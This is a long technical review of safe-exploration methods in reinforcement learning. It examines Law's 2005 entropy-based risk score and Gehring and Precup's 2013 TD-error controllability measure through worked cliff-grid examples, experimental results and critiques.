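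The rewritten formula also shows that the effect of p depends on the scale of the rewards, because Q is in units of reward and the risk score is not. At p = 0.6 and λ = 0.5, the reward term penalizes an action that is certain to cause a fall by the equivalent of 0.75 points of return. This is substantial in Law's grids, where the penalty for a fall is 1 point. In a task where the penalty is 1 point for a step and 100 for a fall, it is less than the penalty for a single step, so the designer would have to rescale the rewards or choose a much higher p.

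### Where the score misjudges danger

The formula is undefined when every action in a state has an expected reward of zero, because the fraction becomes 0/0. This is common in Law's grids, where a square two or more steps from the goal and the cliffs offers no immediate reward or penalty. The natural choice is to set the fraction to zero, which leaves only the entropy term.

A different problem arises when the only danger in a square is small. In a square that touches the cliff only at its lower-right corner, moving right or down carries a 10% chance of slipping over, and moving left or up is safe. The largest expected reward in absolute value is 0.1, so dividing by it turns −0.1 into −1. Both dangerous moves get a risk of 0.82, the same as stepping off in the earlier example. With all values at zero, the agent chooses each of them about 0.1% of the time. Beside the long cliff, it chose each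 26% of the time when the chance of falling was the same 10%, because a much worse move in that square lowered their risk scores.

Yang and Qiu's normalisation suits a single choice, where only the ranking of the gambles matters. But a learner makes a series of choices, and its caution should depend on how large the danger is.

The score also penalizes harmless variety. A step that takes the agent to one of three safe squares with equal probability has an entropy of log 3, or 1.10, so its risk at λ = 0.5 is 0.55. A step that always leads over the cliff to one particular square has a risk of only 0.5. If the agent must choose between these two actions and both have a value of zero, it steps off the cliff about 64% of the time. With λ below about 0.48, the certain fall would get the higher risk score, but four or five equally likely safe squares could reverse the order again, because entropy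 has no upper limit as the number of outcomes grows.

*Normalized Expected Utility-Entropy Measure of Risk* addresses a related problem, that the original measure can mislead when gambles have very different numbers of outcomes. The revised measure divides entropy by the logarithm of the number of outcomes, so the entropy term never exceeds 1. In Law's formula, this change would give the harmless step the same risk score as the certain fall at λ = 0.5 and a lower one at any lower λ. But a coin toss between two safe squares would still get the maximum entropy penalty.

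Fischer and Kleine (2007), in *Remarks on "A measure of risk and a decision-making model"*, questioned whether entropy had a sound theoretical place in Yang and Qiu's measure. They also doubted its usefulness for describing how people choose or advising them how to choose. Law offered her score only as a heuristic for exploration, but she kept the entropy term they criticised.

### Looking two steps ahead

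A one-step score gives no warning until the agent is already where a slip could kill it. Law therefore proposed a two-step version, which adds the average entropy of the next action to that of the present one:

H₂(s, a) = H(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) H(s′, a*), summed over the next states s′

Here a* is the action with the highest value in s′. The expected reward also covers two steps, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

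For example, when the agent is one row further back from the long cliff, no action can lead to a fall on the next step, so the one-step reward term is undefined. In this example, the agent's values are assumed to favour moving right at the edge already, but to be still zero in its present square. Stepping down always takes it to the edge, where the next move has a 10% chance of causing a fall, so the two-step expected reward is −0.1. Moving left or right takes it to the edge only if it slips, which happens 10% of the time, so the expected reward is −0.01, and moving up gives 0.

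Dividing by the largest absolute value, 0.1, turns them into −1, −0.1 and 0, the same values as at the edge. The two-step entropy is again equal for all four actions. With the same parameters, the agent therefore steps down towards the edge 0.1% of the time, as often as the agent at the edge stepped off. This warns the agent early, but it also makes a 10% danger two moves away count as much as certain death on the next move.

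The warning also depends on a*, because the score is calculated as if the agent will take its highest-valued action next, although softmax may pick another. If a* is to move up from the edge, the score omits the two-step danger, even though the agent could still step off at random. Early in learning, the values may be wrong or tied, so the score may be based on a path the agent will not follow.

### Whether the agent can still find the best policy

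Law accepts that an agent avoiding risky states may explore too little of its environment and settle on an inferior policy. She is willing to give up some optimality for survival, but adds that when p is below 1, "optimality can still be achieved in the limit", unlike with methods that alter the action values. Whether this is true depends on the learning algorithm, but she does not distinguish between algorithms.

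The claim is largely right for Q-learning. Its updates do not depend on which action the agent takes next, and softmax gives every action some chance of being chosen at any temperature above zero. The convergence proof therefore still applies, provided that the agent keeps returning to every state and the learning rate declines suitably. p need not be below 1, because an agent that chooses by risk alone still tries every action eventually. After learning, a designer can switch off the risk score and have the agent choose the actions with the highest values.

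With the risk score switched on, the agent can fail to follow the optimal policy even when its table contains it. Suppose one action has a value of 0.8 and a risk of 0.5, and another has a value of 0.5 and a risk of 0.2. At p = 0.6, their utilities are 0.62 and 0.68, so the agent prefers the second action, which has the lower return, however low the temperature.

Sarsa has a further difficulty because its values depend on how the agent explores. If p and T stay fixed, the agent's choices always remain partly random and partly cautious. The values still estimate ordinary return, but for an agent that keeps making risk-adjusted choices, so they are not guaranteed to rank the actions correctly. This also weakens Law's case against altering the values, since a designer who later wants a bolder agent cannot simply read the optimal policy from Sarsa's values.

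To make Sarsa optimal in the limit, the designer would have to reduce both the weight on risk and the temperature towards zero, slowly enough for the agent to keep trying every action. Gehring and Precup state a similar condition for their own safety bonus, whose contribution must decrease over time, but they see little practical use in such a schedule. Law kept p fixed throughout her thesis, but suggested that it could decay on a schedule or change with the agent's circumstances. She gave the example of an agent whose goal lies on the far side of a cliff, which will stay on the safe side until it runs out of resources if it is always cautious.

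## Law's 2005 experiments in cliff worlds

Law tested her score in two simulated 20-by-20 grids. The agent could move up, down, left or right, with the slips and rewards already described. The cliff lies near the agent's route in one grid, while in the other the cliffs are far away and a short, clear path leads from the start to the goal. Each run lasted 100 episodes, and Law averaged her results over 20 runs. In some runs the agent had a correct model of the grid from the start, and in others it had to build one by counting outcomes. She used the two-step risk score in all the tests.

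Law recorded the agent's score in training, its score in tests, the share of episodes that ended in a fall, the share that ended at the goal, and the number of steps the agent survived. When the agent built its own model, she also measured how accurate the model was. Every episode ended either at the goal or over the cliff, so its total reward was +1 or −1, however long it took. A training score of 0.6 therefore means that the agent reached the goal in 80% of episodes and fell in 20%.

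### Slippery ground

Law set λ, the weight on entropy, to 0.5 in the two cliff grids, where a slip was equally likely everywhere. To see how λ affected the agent, she built a third grid in which moves always worked except on a slippery patch, and gave the agent a correct model of it.

With λ = 1, entropy alone determined the risk, and the agent learned a path that stayed far from the patch. With λ = 0, only expected reward counted, and the agent went around the patch much more closely. At λ = 0.5, it again kept away from both the patch and the cliff, though less firmly than at λ = 1. The plain softmax agent took the shortest route, one column from the cliff and straight across the slippery patch.

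This fits the formula, in which entropy makes slippery ground unattractive whether or not a slip can do any harm. But Law shows only the learned policies for this grid and doesn't count falls, so we can't tell whether the wider detour prevented any. There is an early sign of a drawback, since at both λ = 0 and λ = 1 the agent avoided some squares so completely that it learned nothing about which action was best there.

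### How much weight to give safety

The next test varied p, the weight on safety relative to long-term value, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The agent used Sarsa beside the near cliff, with a correct model. The middle values of p did best, and their training scores were higher from the beginning. An agent with a correct model has useful risk scores before it has learned any action values, so it can avoid the edge on its first attempt. At p = 0 the results matched softmax, as expected.

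At p = 1, when the agent ignored long-term value, it wandered for about 40,000 steps per episode and still fell in about 70% of episodes. That is roughly one fall in 57,000 steps, so each step was very safe. But the agent had little to draw it towards the goal, and because every move could slip, it would eventually fall if it wandered for long enough.

The same agent did fairly well in tests. Law suggests that surviving so long gave it many more samples to learn from. The tests must have used the learned action values, since an agent that still chose by risk alone would have kept wandering. This supports her argument for keeping risk out of the values, because the agent could find the goal using values it had learned during 100 episodes of useless behaviour.

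Law kept the temperature at 0.05 for every value of p, so the differences between her curves show the combined effect of more caution and more randomness.

### The cost of learning the model

A correct model includes the position of every cliff. As Law explains earlier in the thesis, a designer who has the full model can compute the best policy by dynamic programming, without any exploration. The tests with a given model show how well the score works when the agent is given knowledge of the dangers, which an agent on an unexplored planet would have to learn.

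When Law's agent built its own model beside the near cliff, it needed about twice as many episodes to reach the same training score with Sarsa, and its test scores were significantly worse. In this setting, the learned policy could be worse than the one from softmax. For a robot, needing twice as many episodes means more falls before it learns to avoid them. Law had objected to training that depends on restarting the agent after fatal mistakes, but her own method depended on such restarts here.

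The errors in the learned models were largest at p = 0 and p = 1 and smallest in between. Law explains that the p = 0 agent died too soon to collect much data, while the p = 1 agent kept returning to the same squares and learned those accurately but ignored the rest. If so, an agent that survives longer collects more data, but an overly cautious one collects it from only a small part of the grid.

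Q-learning lost much less than Sarsa from having to learn the model. Even beside the near cliff, its training and test scores stayed above those of softmax. Law does not explain the difference, but it may be that poor choices based on an inaccurate risk model directly affect Sarsa's updates and not Q-learning's. Law still concentrated on Sarsa, which she considered more realistic because it learns from what the agent actually does.

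### Against softmax, counts and recency

Law then compared her method at p = 0.6 with softmax, a counter-based bonus and a recency-based bonus. She expected her method to do well in the grid with distant cliffs, because the recency bonus would eventually send an agent towards them, while an agent that avoids risk can go straight to the goal.

With Sarsa, Law's method had higher training and test scores than all three other methods in three of the four settings, which were the far-cliff grid with either a given or a learned model and the near cliff with a given model. The exception was the near cliff with a learned model, the setting closest to real use because the danger is on the agent's route and the agent has to discover it. Law attributes the gains in the other settings to fewer falls and to the extra experience the agent gets by surviving longer.

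The two bonuses generally produced better training scores than softmax but worse test scores. It is unclear whether Law tested them fairly. She reports that the constant in each was 400. If she multiplied the bonus by 400, as the recency formula implies, it would have been much larger than the action values, which never exceed 1 in size, and the agent would have explored almost without regard to reward. If she divided by 400, the recency bonus for an action untried for 400 steps would have been only 0.05.

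Law used a learning rate of 0.25 and a temperature of 0.05 for every method. She describes these settings as optimised for performance but does not say for which method. She also does not report results for a softmax agent at a temperature of 0.125, the effective temperature of the risk-directed agent at p = 0.6. That comparison would have shown what the risk score adds when both agents are equally random.

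The missing comparison might not have weakened her case, because a more random softmax agent would probably have fallen more often. A less random one might have been harder to beat. Some evidence for this comes from a shorter paper that Law wrote with Melanie Coggan, Precup and Ratitch for an August 2005 workshop, published in *Proceedings of the IJCAI 2005 Workshop on Planning and Learning*, edited by Bulitko and Koenig (2005). The four researchers tuned the learning rate and temperature separately for each method, and for ordinary softmax they settled on a temperature of 0.01 in every setting, a fifth of the value in the thesis.

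### Cake or cheese

The workshop experiments reused the near-cliff grid and added one with two goals, a piece of cheese worth +1 and a piece of cake worth only +0.01. The agent can take a short path to the cake, a long and fairly safe path to the cheese, or a shorter but more dangerous one to the cheese.

| | Thesis | Workshop paper |
|---|---|---|
| Grids compared | Near cliff, far cliff | Near cliff, cake or cheese |
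| Training episodes | 100 | 200 (near cliff), 1,000 (cake or cheese) |
| Step limit in training | None reported | 4,000 |
| Learning rate and temperature | Same for all methods | Tuned for each method |
| Risk score | Two-step | One-step and two-step |

With a given model, a higher p meant fewer falls in both grids, for values of p up to 0.8. The step limit may partly explain this, since an agent still wandering after 4,000 steps counts as neither fallen nor successful. In the thesis, where the most cautious agent could wander ten times as long, most of its episodes ended in a fall.

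In the cake-or-cheese grid, a higher p also made the agent settle for the cake more often, especially early in training, giving up 99% of the available reward to avoid the more dangerous or longer journey. This happened with both given and learned models.

The results with a learned model were weaker. The workshop paper reports that risk-directed exploration with the one-step score did no better in training than the other directed methods. The two-step score led to longer lives and bigger differences between values of p.

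The agent fell in a comparable share of episodes with the two-step score and with TD(λ) at λ = 0.7. TD(λ) is a standard extension of temporal-difference learning that applies each TD error to recently visited states as well as the latest one. Its λ controls how quickly this effect fades and is unrelated to the weight on entropy. After a fall, TD(λ) lowers the values of several moves that led to the edge, so the agent can turn away sooner next time without a separate measure of risk.

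The TD(λ) agent also chose the cake significantly less often, going for the better reward instead, and its episodes were much shorter. The two agents fell about equally often, so the shorter episodes do not mean that it was more reckless. These results seriously challenge the risk score, because a general-purpose learning method gave similar protection with less of the excessive caution. The thesis mentions the similar fall rates but not the difference in how often the agents chose the cake.

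Law presents the positive results mainly as curves and reports no statistical tests. If each point on a curve averages 20 episodes, one from each run, then a true fall rate of 20% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so small gaps between curves could be due to chance. The grids also have only 400 squares, few enough for the agent to store each one separately. A robot with cameras would rarely see the same state twice, so it could not build its risk model by counting, as Law's agent does.

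### The goal on the far side

Law accepted that a cautious agent may explore too little to find the best policy. The workshop paper describes a milder drawback, slower learning of the optimal policy. Her experiments give mixed evidence, since the cautious agent lived longer and collected more data but left parts of the grid unexplored.

Her other objection, that a cautious agent may never cross a danger that lies between it and its goal, is harder to answer. Neither of her cliff grids tests this properly, because steps carry no penalty and the agent has no supplies to run out of. The 40,000-step episodes at p = 1 come closest to testing it.

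Much later systems have the same difficulty. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that risk aversion makes agents explore conservatively, so they typically learn worse policies and sometimes fail to reach their goal. In a grid with a short, risky path and a long, safer one, an existing risk-averse method explored too little to find the safer path.

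Law replied that an agent should avoid risk at some times and seek it at others. Her main evidence came from an experiment by Caraco and colleagues (1990) on yellow-eyed juncos, small seed-eating birds. The birds chose between a feeding station that always gave the same number of seeds and one that gave either many or few, with equal probability. At 19°C they preferred the constant station. At 1°C, when they needed more energy to stay warm, they switched to the variable one.

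Law describes the choice as three seeds against none or six. *Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) gives it as four seeds against one or seven. In both versions the two stations have the same average, so a bird that cared only about the average would have had no preference.

The usual explanation is that a small bird has to build up enough reserves by nightfall to survive until morning. Suppose it has one choice, between a guaranteed four seeds and an even chance of getting one or seven. If it needs three seeds to survive a warm night, four are enough, while the gamble would starve it half the time. If it needs six to survive a cold night, four would leave it certain to die, while the gamble gives it an even chance of surviving. The bird should therefore take the guaranteed seeds when the average is enough to live on, and gamble when it is not.

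The junco example does not really support Law's conclusion that a measure of risk, instead of expected utility, could be useful for judging an option. If surviving the night is worth 1 and starving is worth 0, the safe station has an expected utility of 1 on the warm night and 0 on the cold one, while the gamble has 0.5 on both. Maximising expected utility therefore produces the switch from the safe station to the gamble on the cold night. A reinforcement learner could make the same switch with ordinary action values if its state included its reserves and its reward depended on survival.

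There is also some doubt about how common the switch is. Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 studies of foraging animals. The animals mostly avoided variable amounts of food and were sometimes indifferent to the variability, and their energy needs affected this preference in only some studies. They always preferred variable delays before food. The junco experiment was better controlled than the earlier ones by Caraco and his colleagues, in which a larger meal also meant a longer wait for the next trial. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, added newer cases of rats, pigeons and monkeys that preferred variable amounts, and concluded that no simple general account yet fits the evidence.

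The word "risk" also has different meanings in the two subjects. Kacelnik and Bateson use it only for variance and explicitly exclude danger from predators. Neither feeding station could kill a junco, whereas a cliff destroys a robot. Law does mention a study closer to her problem, in which sticklebacks, which are small fish, changed their feeding behaviour when a predator was near.

Even so, the birds illustrate a flexibility that her agent lacked. Because p was fixed, the agent was equally cautious whether it had plenty of time or was about to run out of power. Law left open how an agent should adjust p as its situation changes. The agent would have to know what it still needs and what it could gain by taking the risk, and her score measures neither.

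She also suggested looking more than two steps ahead, learning at a coarser level which whole regions are dangerous, or learning long-term risk by temporal-difference (TD) updates, in the same way as return. She noted that TD updates would need a risk measure with suitable properties such as additivity, which means that the risk of a path is the sum of the risks of its steps. Entropy is additive because the uncertainty of a sequence of moves is the sum of the average uncertainties at each step, but the reward term is not, because its divisor changes from one square to the next. When Gehring and Precup returned to the problem in 2013, they dropped both terms and computed their score from the TD errors.

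## Gehring and Precup's 2013 method of avoiding large prediction errors

To compute Law's score, an agent needs the probability of every possible next state, which it can estimate only if it visits the same states repeatedly. Gehring and Precup wanted a method for agents that receive images or large amounts of sensor data. They note that the existing directed methods for such problems either worked on stored batches of data or built a model whose computational requirements grew with the square of the number of features (the numbers that describe a state). With 5,000 features, such a model can have 25 million entries.

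Gehring and Precup's alternative is to keep a running average of the size of the TD error, which Sarsa already computes at every step to correct one action value. If the errors for an action are usually small, they call the action controllable. They argue that, to stay safe, an agent should look for places where the effects of its actions are easy to predict.

### A running average of absolute errors

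Under a fixed policy, the controllability of a state-action pair is minus its expected absolute TD error:

C(s, a) = −E|δ|, averaged over the occasions when the agent takes action a in state s

C is never positive. Its highest possible value is zero, which means that the next reward and state never give the agent any reason to change its estimate. After each step, the agent updates C for the action it has just taken:

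C(s, a) ← C(s, a) − α′(|δ| + C(s, a))

This moves C a fraction α′ of the way towards −|δ|. For example, suppose an action ends the episode with a reward of either 4.5 or −6.5, with equal chance. Its average reward is −1. If its action value stays at −1, the TD error is always +5.5 or −5.5, so the absolute error is always 5.5. With α′ = 0.1 and C starting at 0, the first three visits give

0 − 0.1 × (5.5 + 0) = −0.55

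−0.55 − 0.1 × (5.5 − 0.55) = −1.045

−1.045 − 0.1 × (5.5 − 1.045) = −1.49

Each visit closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so C needs 22 visits to get 90% of the way to −5.5.

In practice C learns more slowly than this because Gehring and Precup set α′ = βα with β below 1. They want the action values to settle sooner than C, so that the errors going into the average are less noisy. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, α′ is 0.01, and C needs 230 visits to get 90% of the way.

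In a table, the method adds one entry for each state-action pair and a fixed, small amount of arithmetic per step, however many states there are. For problems too large for a table, Gehring and Precup use linear function approximation. The agent describes each state by a list of features φ(s), multiplies each feature by a weight, and adds up the results. It already does this for Q, and it keeps a second list of weights, wₐ, for the controllability of each action:

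C(s, a) = wₐ · φ(s)

wₐ ← wₐ − α′(|δ| + wₐ · φ(s)) φ(s)

The cost per step is now proportional to the number of features, as it is for Sarsa's own update.

Suppose three features of the present state equal 1, the rest equal 0, and all the weights start at 0. With α′ = 0.1, an absolute error of 6 lowers three weights to −0.6 each, so C for that action falls to −1.8. In any other state that has only one of these features, C for the same action is now −0.6, even if the agent has never been there. Law's agent had to learn about the drop from each square separately, whereas this agent can apply what it learned in one state to others. This helps if the states share a relevant feature, such as being close to an edge, but if they share only the colour of the floor, the agent avoids somewhere harmless.

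### Why not the standard deviation

The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, squares errors before averaging them, so a few extreme errors have a lot of influence. Gehring and Precup prefer the mean absolute deviation because TD errors depend on value estimates that keep changing, which makes them very noisy. If 99 errors have a size of 1 and one has a size of 100, the mean absolute error is about 2, while the root mean squared error is about 10.

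Mean absolute error suits a statistician who regards extreme errors as mistakes in the data, but for an agent beside a cliff, an extreme error may result from a fall. Law had already complained that variance can understate rare disasters, and mean absolute error understates them more. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100 points has about the same variance as a coin toss that wins or loses 3.16 points, but its mean absolute deviation is only 0.2, compared with 3.16 for the coin toss.

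Precup later returned to squared errors in *Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018), which defines controllability as minus the expected squared TD error for agents that choose among multi-step behaviours called options. Under that definition, the coin toss and the rare disaster both score about −10. The paper also adds controllability to the training objective, so the agent adjusts its policy to raise a weighted sum of expected return and controllability, whereas in the 2013 method controllability affects only the choice of the next action.

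### Choosing by value and controllability

The agent picks the action with the highest total

Q(s, a) + ωC(s, a)

where ω sets the weight of controllability. With ω = 0, the agent goes by value alone. Suppose one action has a value of −10 and a controllability of −5.5, and another has a value of −12 and a controllability of 0. The agent prefers the erratic action until ω exceeds about 0.36. Gehring and Precup point out that one could also reward low controllability, which is what several later exploration methods do.

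Because C is in the same units as the rewards, ω doesn't depend on their scale. If a designer multiplies every reward by 100, both terms grow by a factor of 100 and the agent makes the same choices. With Law's score, the same change would make the agent much less cautious.

Gehring and Precup suggest combining the rule with ε-greedy so that the agent keeps trying every action. But the random steps don't depend on C. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, an agent in a square beside a cliff still steps off 3.3% of the time, however bad the score for stepping off. C can help only by changing the agent's non-random choices, for example by keeping it out of that square.

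The method also does not protect an agent that has not yet encountered the danger. Gehring and Precup do not state a starting value for C. Zero is the natural choice because action values usually start there too, but it is also the highest possible controllability, so an untried action looks perfectly controllable. Suppose an agent beside a cliff has tried right, up and left once each, at a penalty of 1 point per step. With α = 0.1 and α′ = 0.01, each of these actions now has a value of −0.1 and a controllability of −0.01. Stepping off the cliff still has zero for both, so it scores highest, and raising ω only increases its lead. The agent therefore steps off with probability 90%.

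The agent becomes cautious about the drop only after it falls. The fall produces a prediction error of −100 and lowers the value to −10 and the controllability to −1. García and Fernández object to this delay, as they did with Law's score, and suggest combining such scores with a teacher whom the agent can ask for help in unfamiliar states.

A designer could instead start C at a low number such as −50, so that every untried action looks dangerous. One uneventful try would raise an action's controllability to −49.51. At ω = 1 this gain outweighs the 0.1 points lost in value, so the agent would tend to repeat whatever it tried first and try the other actions mainly on its random steps. This is safer if the first action was harmless, but the agent would explore very narrowly.

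The rule also has an odd effect on good news. When an action's value and controllability are both zero, its first TD error changes the total by

α(δ − ωβ|δ|)

This weights good and bad surprises as Mihatsch and Neuneier did, with κ = ωβ, but the action value keeps its ordinary meaning. They kept κ below 1, whereas the 2013 method does not limit ωβ. With β = 0.1, ωβ exceeds 1 when ω is above 10, and then even a good surprise makes an action less attractive. For example, if an untried action unexpectedly gives a reward of 10, its value rises to 1 and its controllability falls to −0.1. At ω = 20 the total is −1, lower than the total for an action the agent has never tried.

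### What goes into the average

The TD error mixes noise and ignorance, so C does too. The earlier example had a steady action that always gives +1 and a random one that gives +1 or −1 with equal chance. All estimates start at zero, with α = 0.1 and α′ = 0.01. The table gives C for both actions, averaged over many runs for the random one.

| Tries | Remaining error in the steady action's value | C, steady action | C, random action |
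|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| 25 | 0.07 | −0.078 | −0.222 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | −0.041 | −0.634 |
| 500 | practically 0 | −0.001 | −0.993 |

After one try, the two actions have the same score. The steady action's controllability then falls for about 25 tries, as the agent's early mistakes enter the average, and recovers as they fade. The random action's controllability settles near −1. C therefore measures mostly ignorance at first and noise later, but the change is slow because C is updated slowly. After 100 tries, the agent knows the steady action's value almost exactly, but that action's controllability is still about half as negative as at its lowest.

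Gehring and Precup write that controllability (C) increases as the agent learns better values, until it reflects only the variance in the return, so the agent first explores actions that lead to stable or familiar states. If C starts at zero, though, it has to fall before it can rise. Learning also doesn't remove the effect of noise. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) shows that the expected squared TD error includes the variance of the target, so a learner that prioritizes large TD errors oversamples the noisiest option.

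C also does not exactly end up reflecting the variance in the return. *Fast Gradient-Descent Methods for Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Sutton, Maei and colleagues, 2009) gives an example that shows why. An agent moves from its starting state to one of two others, with equal chance. One always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, so the correct values are 0.5 for the starting state and 1 and 0 for the others. With these values, the first step always has an error of +0.5 or −0.5, and the second step has none.

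If we add a corridor that always leads to the starting state, the return from the corridor is just as uncertain, but the TD error there is zero, so walking down it looks perfectly controllable. C is low only for the step on which chance decides the outcome. Like Law's basic score, it doesn't reflect the danger when an agent is walking reliably towards a state where a coin toss will decide whether it survives.

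In a second version of the example, the agent begins in one of two states that have identical features. One always leads to the reward of 1, and the other always leads to 0. Nothing after the start is random, but the agent has to give both states the same value, so its errors stay at ±0.5 however much data it collects. With function approximation, C therefore also reflects the limits of the agent's features.

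The agent's own behaviour also contributes. On the path beside the cliff, in a grid where moves never slip, moving right leads to a square whose entries are −10 for right, −12 for up, −14 for left and −100 for stepping off. Under Gehring and Precup's version of ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, the agent goes right again 90% of the time and takes each of the other actions 3.3% of the time. The average value of the next square is −13.2, so with the 1-point penalty for the step, the value of moving right settles at −14.2.

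Sarsa's error for this move is usually +3.2, but it is −86.8 when the agent's next action is to step off. The average absolute error is about 5.8, so at ω = 1 the agent treats the move as nearly 6 points worse than its value. The method can thus make an agent avoid places, such as an edge, where its own random steps would be dangerous. Q-learning would not protect the agent this way, because its error uses the highest value in the next square whatever the agent does there. Once Q-learning's values were correct, C for walking along the edge would return to zero.

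This also qualifies Gehring and Precup's remark that the expected absolute error stays above zero unless the environment is deterministic. This grid is deterministic, but the error stays above zero because the policy is random. Changing the policy, for example by reducing ε to zero, also changes C, although stepping off the cliff is as dangerous as before.

### A convergence claim for a fixed policy

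If the policy never changes, the action values converge under the usual conditions on the learning rate, and the TD errors settle into a stable pattern whose average C can estimate. Gehring and Precup claim that the agent can learn the action values and C at the same time, with a table or with linear function approximation, and that C will approach the correct average as data accumulates. They add that C is a biased estimate, so it can be wrong on average after a limited number of visits.

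They only sketch a proof, which joins the weights for Q and C into one list and applies a theorem by Borkar and Meyn, as Sutton and colleagues had done for a different algorithm. That algorithm also learns a second set of weights from the TD errors, and its update for them is almost the same as the one for C, but with δ in place of −|δ|.

The proof does not carry over unchanged, because Sutton and colleagues rely on the average update being linear in the weights, and the absolute value makes it nonlinear. They also prove convergence for an algorithm that learns at two speeds, but its second set of weights learns faster than the values, whereas C learns more slowly. Neither difference seems serious. Under a fixed policy, C has no effect on Q, so Q converges and C then averages errors that have stopped changing. The claim is therefore plausible, though Gehring and Precup left out the full argument.

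The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that uses C to choose its actions, which is the purpose of the method. In that case, C affects the policy, the policy affects the errors, and the errors affect C. A guarantee for such an agent would require the policy to change slowly and smoothly, but an agent that picks the highest total can switch actions after a tiny change in C. It would also require the influence of C to fade over time. Gehring and Precup kept ω fixed in their experiments, so they offer no guarantee for the version they tested.

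The agent may avoid an action because of errors that came only from its own ignorance. Suppose a harmless action has large errors early on, and the agent switches to another. It now takes the first action only on random steps, about 3.3% of the time. At α′ = 0.01, the old errors' contribution to C takes about 230 tries of the action to fall by 90%, even if every new error is zero, and those tries take about 6,900 visits to the state.

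Gehring and Precup also say that controllability does not distort the optimal values, and García and Fernández say that keeping such a measure separate from the values allows the optimal values and policies to be recovered later. With Sarsa and a fixed ω, however, the table holds the values of a cautious and partly random agent, as it did with Law's score. Q-learning could recover the optimal values if the agent kept trying every action, but the designer would lose the warning about the agent's own random steps.

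### Other meanings of controllability

In control theory, a system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Ratitch and Precup used "forward controllability" to mean how much the agent's choices will matter in the state it reaches next. Both concern the agent's power over where it goes, regardless of rewards or what the agent has learned. C is instead based on rewards and the agent's estimates, and does not depend on whether the agent has any such power.

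"Predictability of value" would have been a more accurate name for C than "controllability", because C can be higher for a robot with no control over its position than for one with full control. One robot is on a turntable that throws it left or right with equal chance, whatever it tries to do. It can't control where it lands, and moving onto the turntable has a forward controllability of zero. But if both sides are worth the same, every TD error on the turntable is zero once the values are correct, so C is at its maximum. A second robot can drive wherever it likes because its moves always work, but each move also gains or loses it 5.5 points at random, which gives it a C of −5.5.

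### Entropy and TD error compared

Law's score and C can lead to opposite conclusions about the same action. The table compares outcome entropy, the part of Law's score that measures unpredictability, with C in four cases. In each case, the agent has fully learned the values, and its later actions add no randomness.

| Case | Outcome entropy | C |
|---|---|---|
| The next state is certain, but the reward is 4.5 or −6.5 with equal chance | 0 | −5.5 |
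| Three next states are equally likely and worth the same | 1.10 | 0 |
| The action always leads to a fall, with a reward of −100 | 0 | 0 |
| There is a 5% chance of death, for a return of −100, and otherwise the return is 50 | 0.20 | −14.25 |

When only the reward is random, only C changes. The entropy is zero because the agent always reaches the same state, and Law's other term uses the average reward, which is −1. Her score is therefore the same for the gamble as for an ordinary step with a reward of −1. This could matter for a robot that sometimes damages a wheel but ends up in the same place either way, if its state doesn't include the wheel's condition.

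When the next state is random but doesn't affect the return, the randomness changes the entropy but not C. C improves most clearly on Law's score in this case, because Law's score could rate a step that lands at random on one of three safe squares as riskier than a certain fall. C also doesn't depend on how the programmer labels the states. Merging two states of equal value lowers the entropy but leaves the TD errors unchanged.

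Once the agent has fully learned that an action always leads to a fall, neither measure of spread identifies the action as risky. Law relies on her expected-reward term to raise the risk, and Gehring and Precup rely on the action value of −100. C drops only slightly while the agent is still learning. With α = 0.1 and α′ = 0.01, it reaches a minimum of about −7.8 after 25 falls, when the action value is already about −93, and then rises back towards zero.

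A very high ω can make the agent prefer to fall. In the cliff example with Sarsa, walking along the edge had a value of −14.2 and a controllability of about −5.8, while stepping off had a value of −100 and a controllability of 0. If these were the only two choices and these numbers stayed the same, an agent with ω above about 15 would step off because the result is certain. Gaskett's pessimistic agent also jumped, but for a different reason.

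The 5% chance of death is the kind of danger Law had in mind, and here both measures register it. With ω above about 0.18, the agent chooses a safe return of 40 over the risky action's average return of 42.5.

But reversing the gamble, to a 95% chance of a return of 35 and a 5% chance of 185, leaves the average at 42.5, the entropy at 0.20 and C at −14.25. The agent therefore avoids a rare windfall exactly as much as a rare death. Law's expected-reward term doesn't distinguish the two gambles either if every outcome is immediate, because their average rewards are then equal. It does distinguish them if only the rare outcome is immediate and the usual return comes later, because the average immediate reward is then −5 for the rare death and +9.25 for the windfall.

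Gehring and Precup argued that an agent that avoids noisy regions should also learn faster and more reliably, because large random errors disturb its value estimates.

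## The 2013 experiments on a grid, hidden states and a helicopter

Gehring and Precup tested this argument in three simulated tasks: a grid with noisy squares, a small maze in which several places look the same, and a helicopter that has to hover in the wind. In each, they compared a learner that used controllability with one that ignored it (ω = 0).

### A grid with noisy squares

The agent starts on a random square of an 18-by-18 grid and has 150 steps to reach a fixed goal. Its moves always work, even on the rectangular patches that Gehring and Precup call slippery. Only the reward for leaving a slippery square is random.

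| Move | Reward | Average reward | Mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an ordinary square | Always −1 | −1 | 0 |
| From a slippery square | Anything from −12 to 10, all equally likely | −1 | 5.5 |
| Into the outer wall | Always −10 | −10 | 0 |

The midpoint between −12 and 10 is −1, so both kinds of square have the same average reward. Rewards from the slippery range are 5.5 points from that midpoint on average, and at most 11. An agent that maximises expected return therefore has no reason to avoid the patches. The only harmful mistake in this grid is walking into the wall, and the reward for that move is perfectly predictable, so only the action value can discourage it. The experiment therefore tests whether the agent avoids noise rather than harm.

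Gehring and Precup ran 10,000 trials of 2,400 episodes each. The agent's controllability estimates correctly identified the slippery patches. At several learning rates, the agent learned faster than plain Sarsa and its returns varied less. Intermediate values of ω gave the most stable results at the end of training.

Avoiding the slippery patches almost automatically reduces the variation in the return. Each slippery square on a route adds about 40 to the variance, so crossing five adds a standard deviation of about 14 points. Going around a patch often adds no steps, because a grid has many equally short routes. If the goal is ten squares to the right and ten down, there are 184,756 shortest routes.

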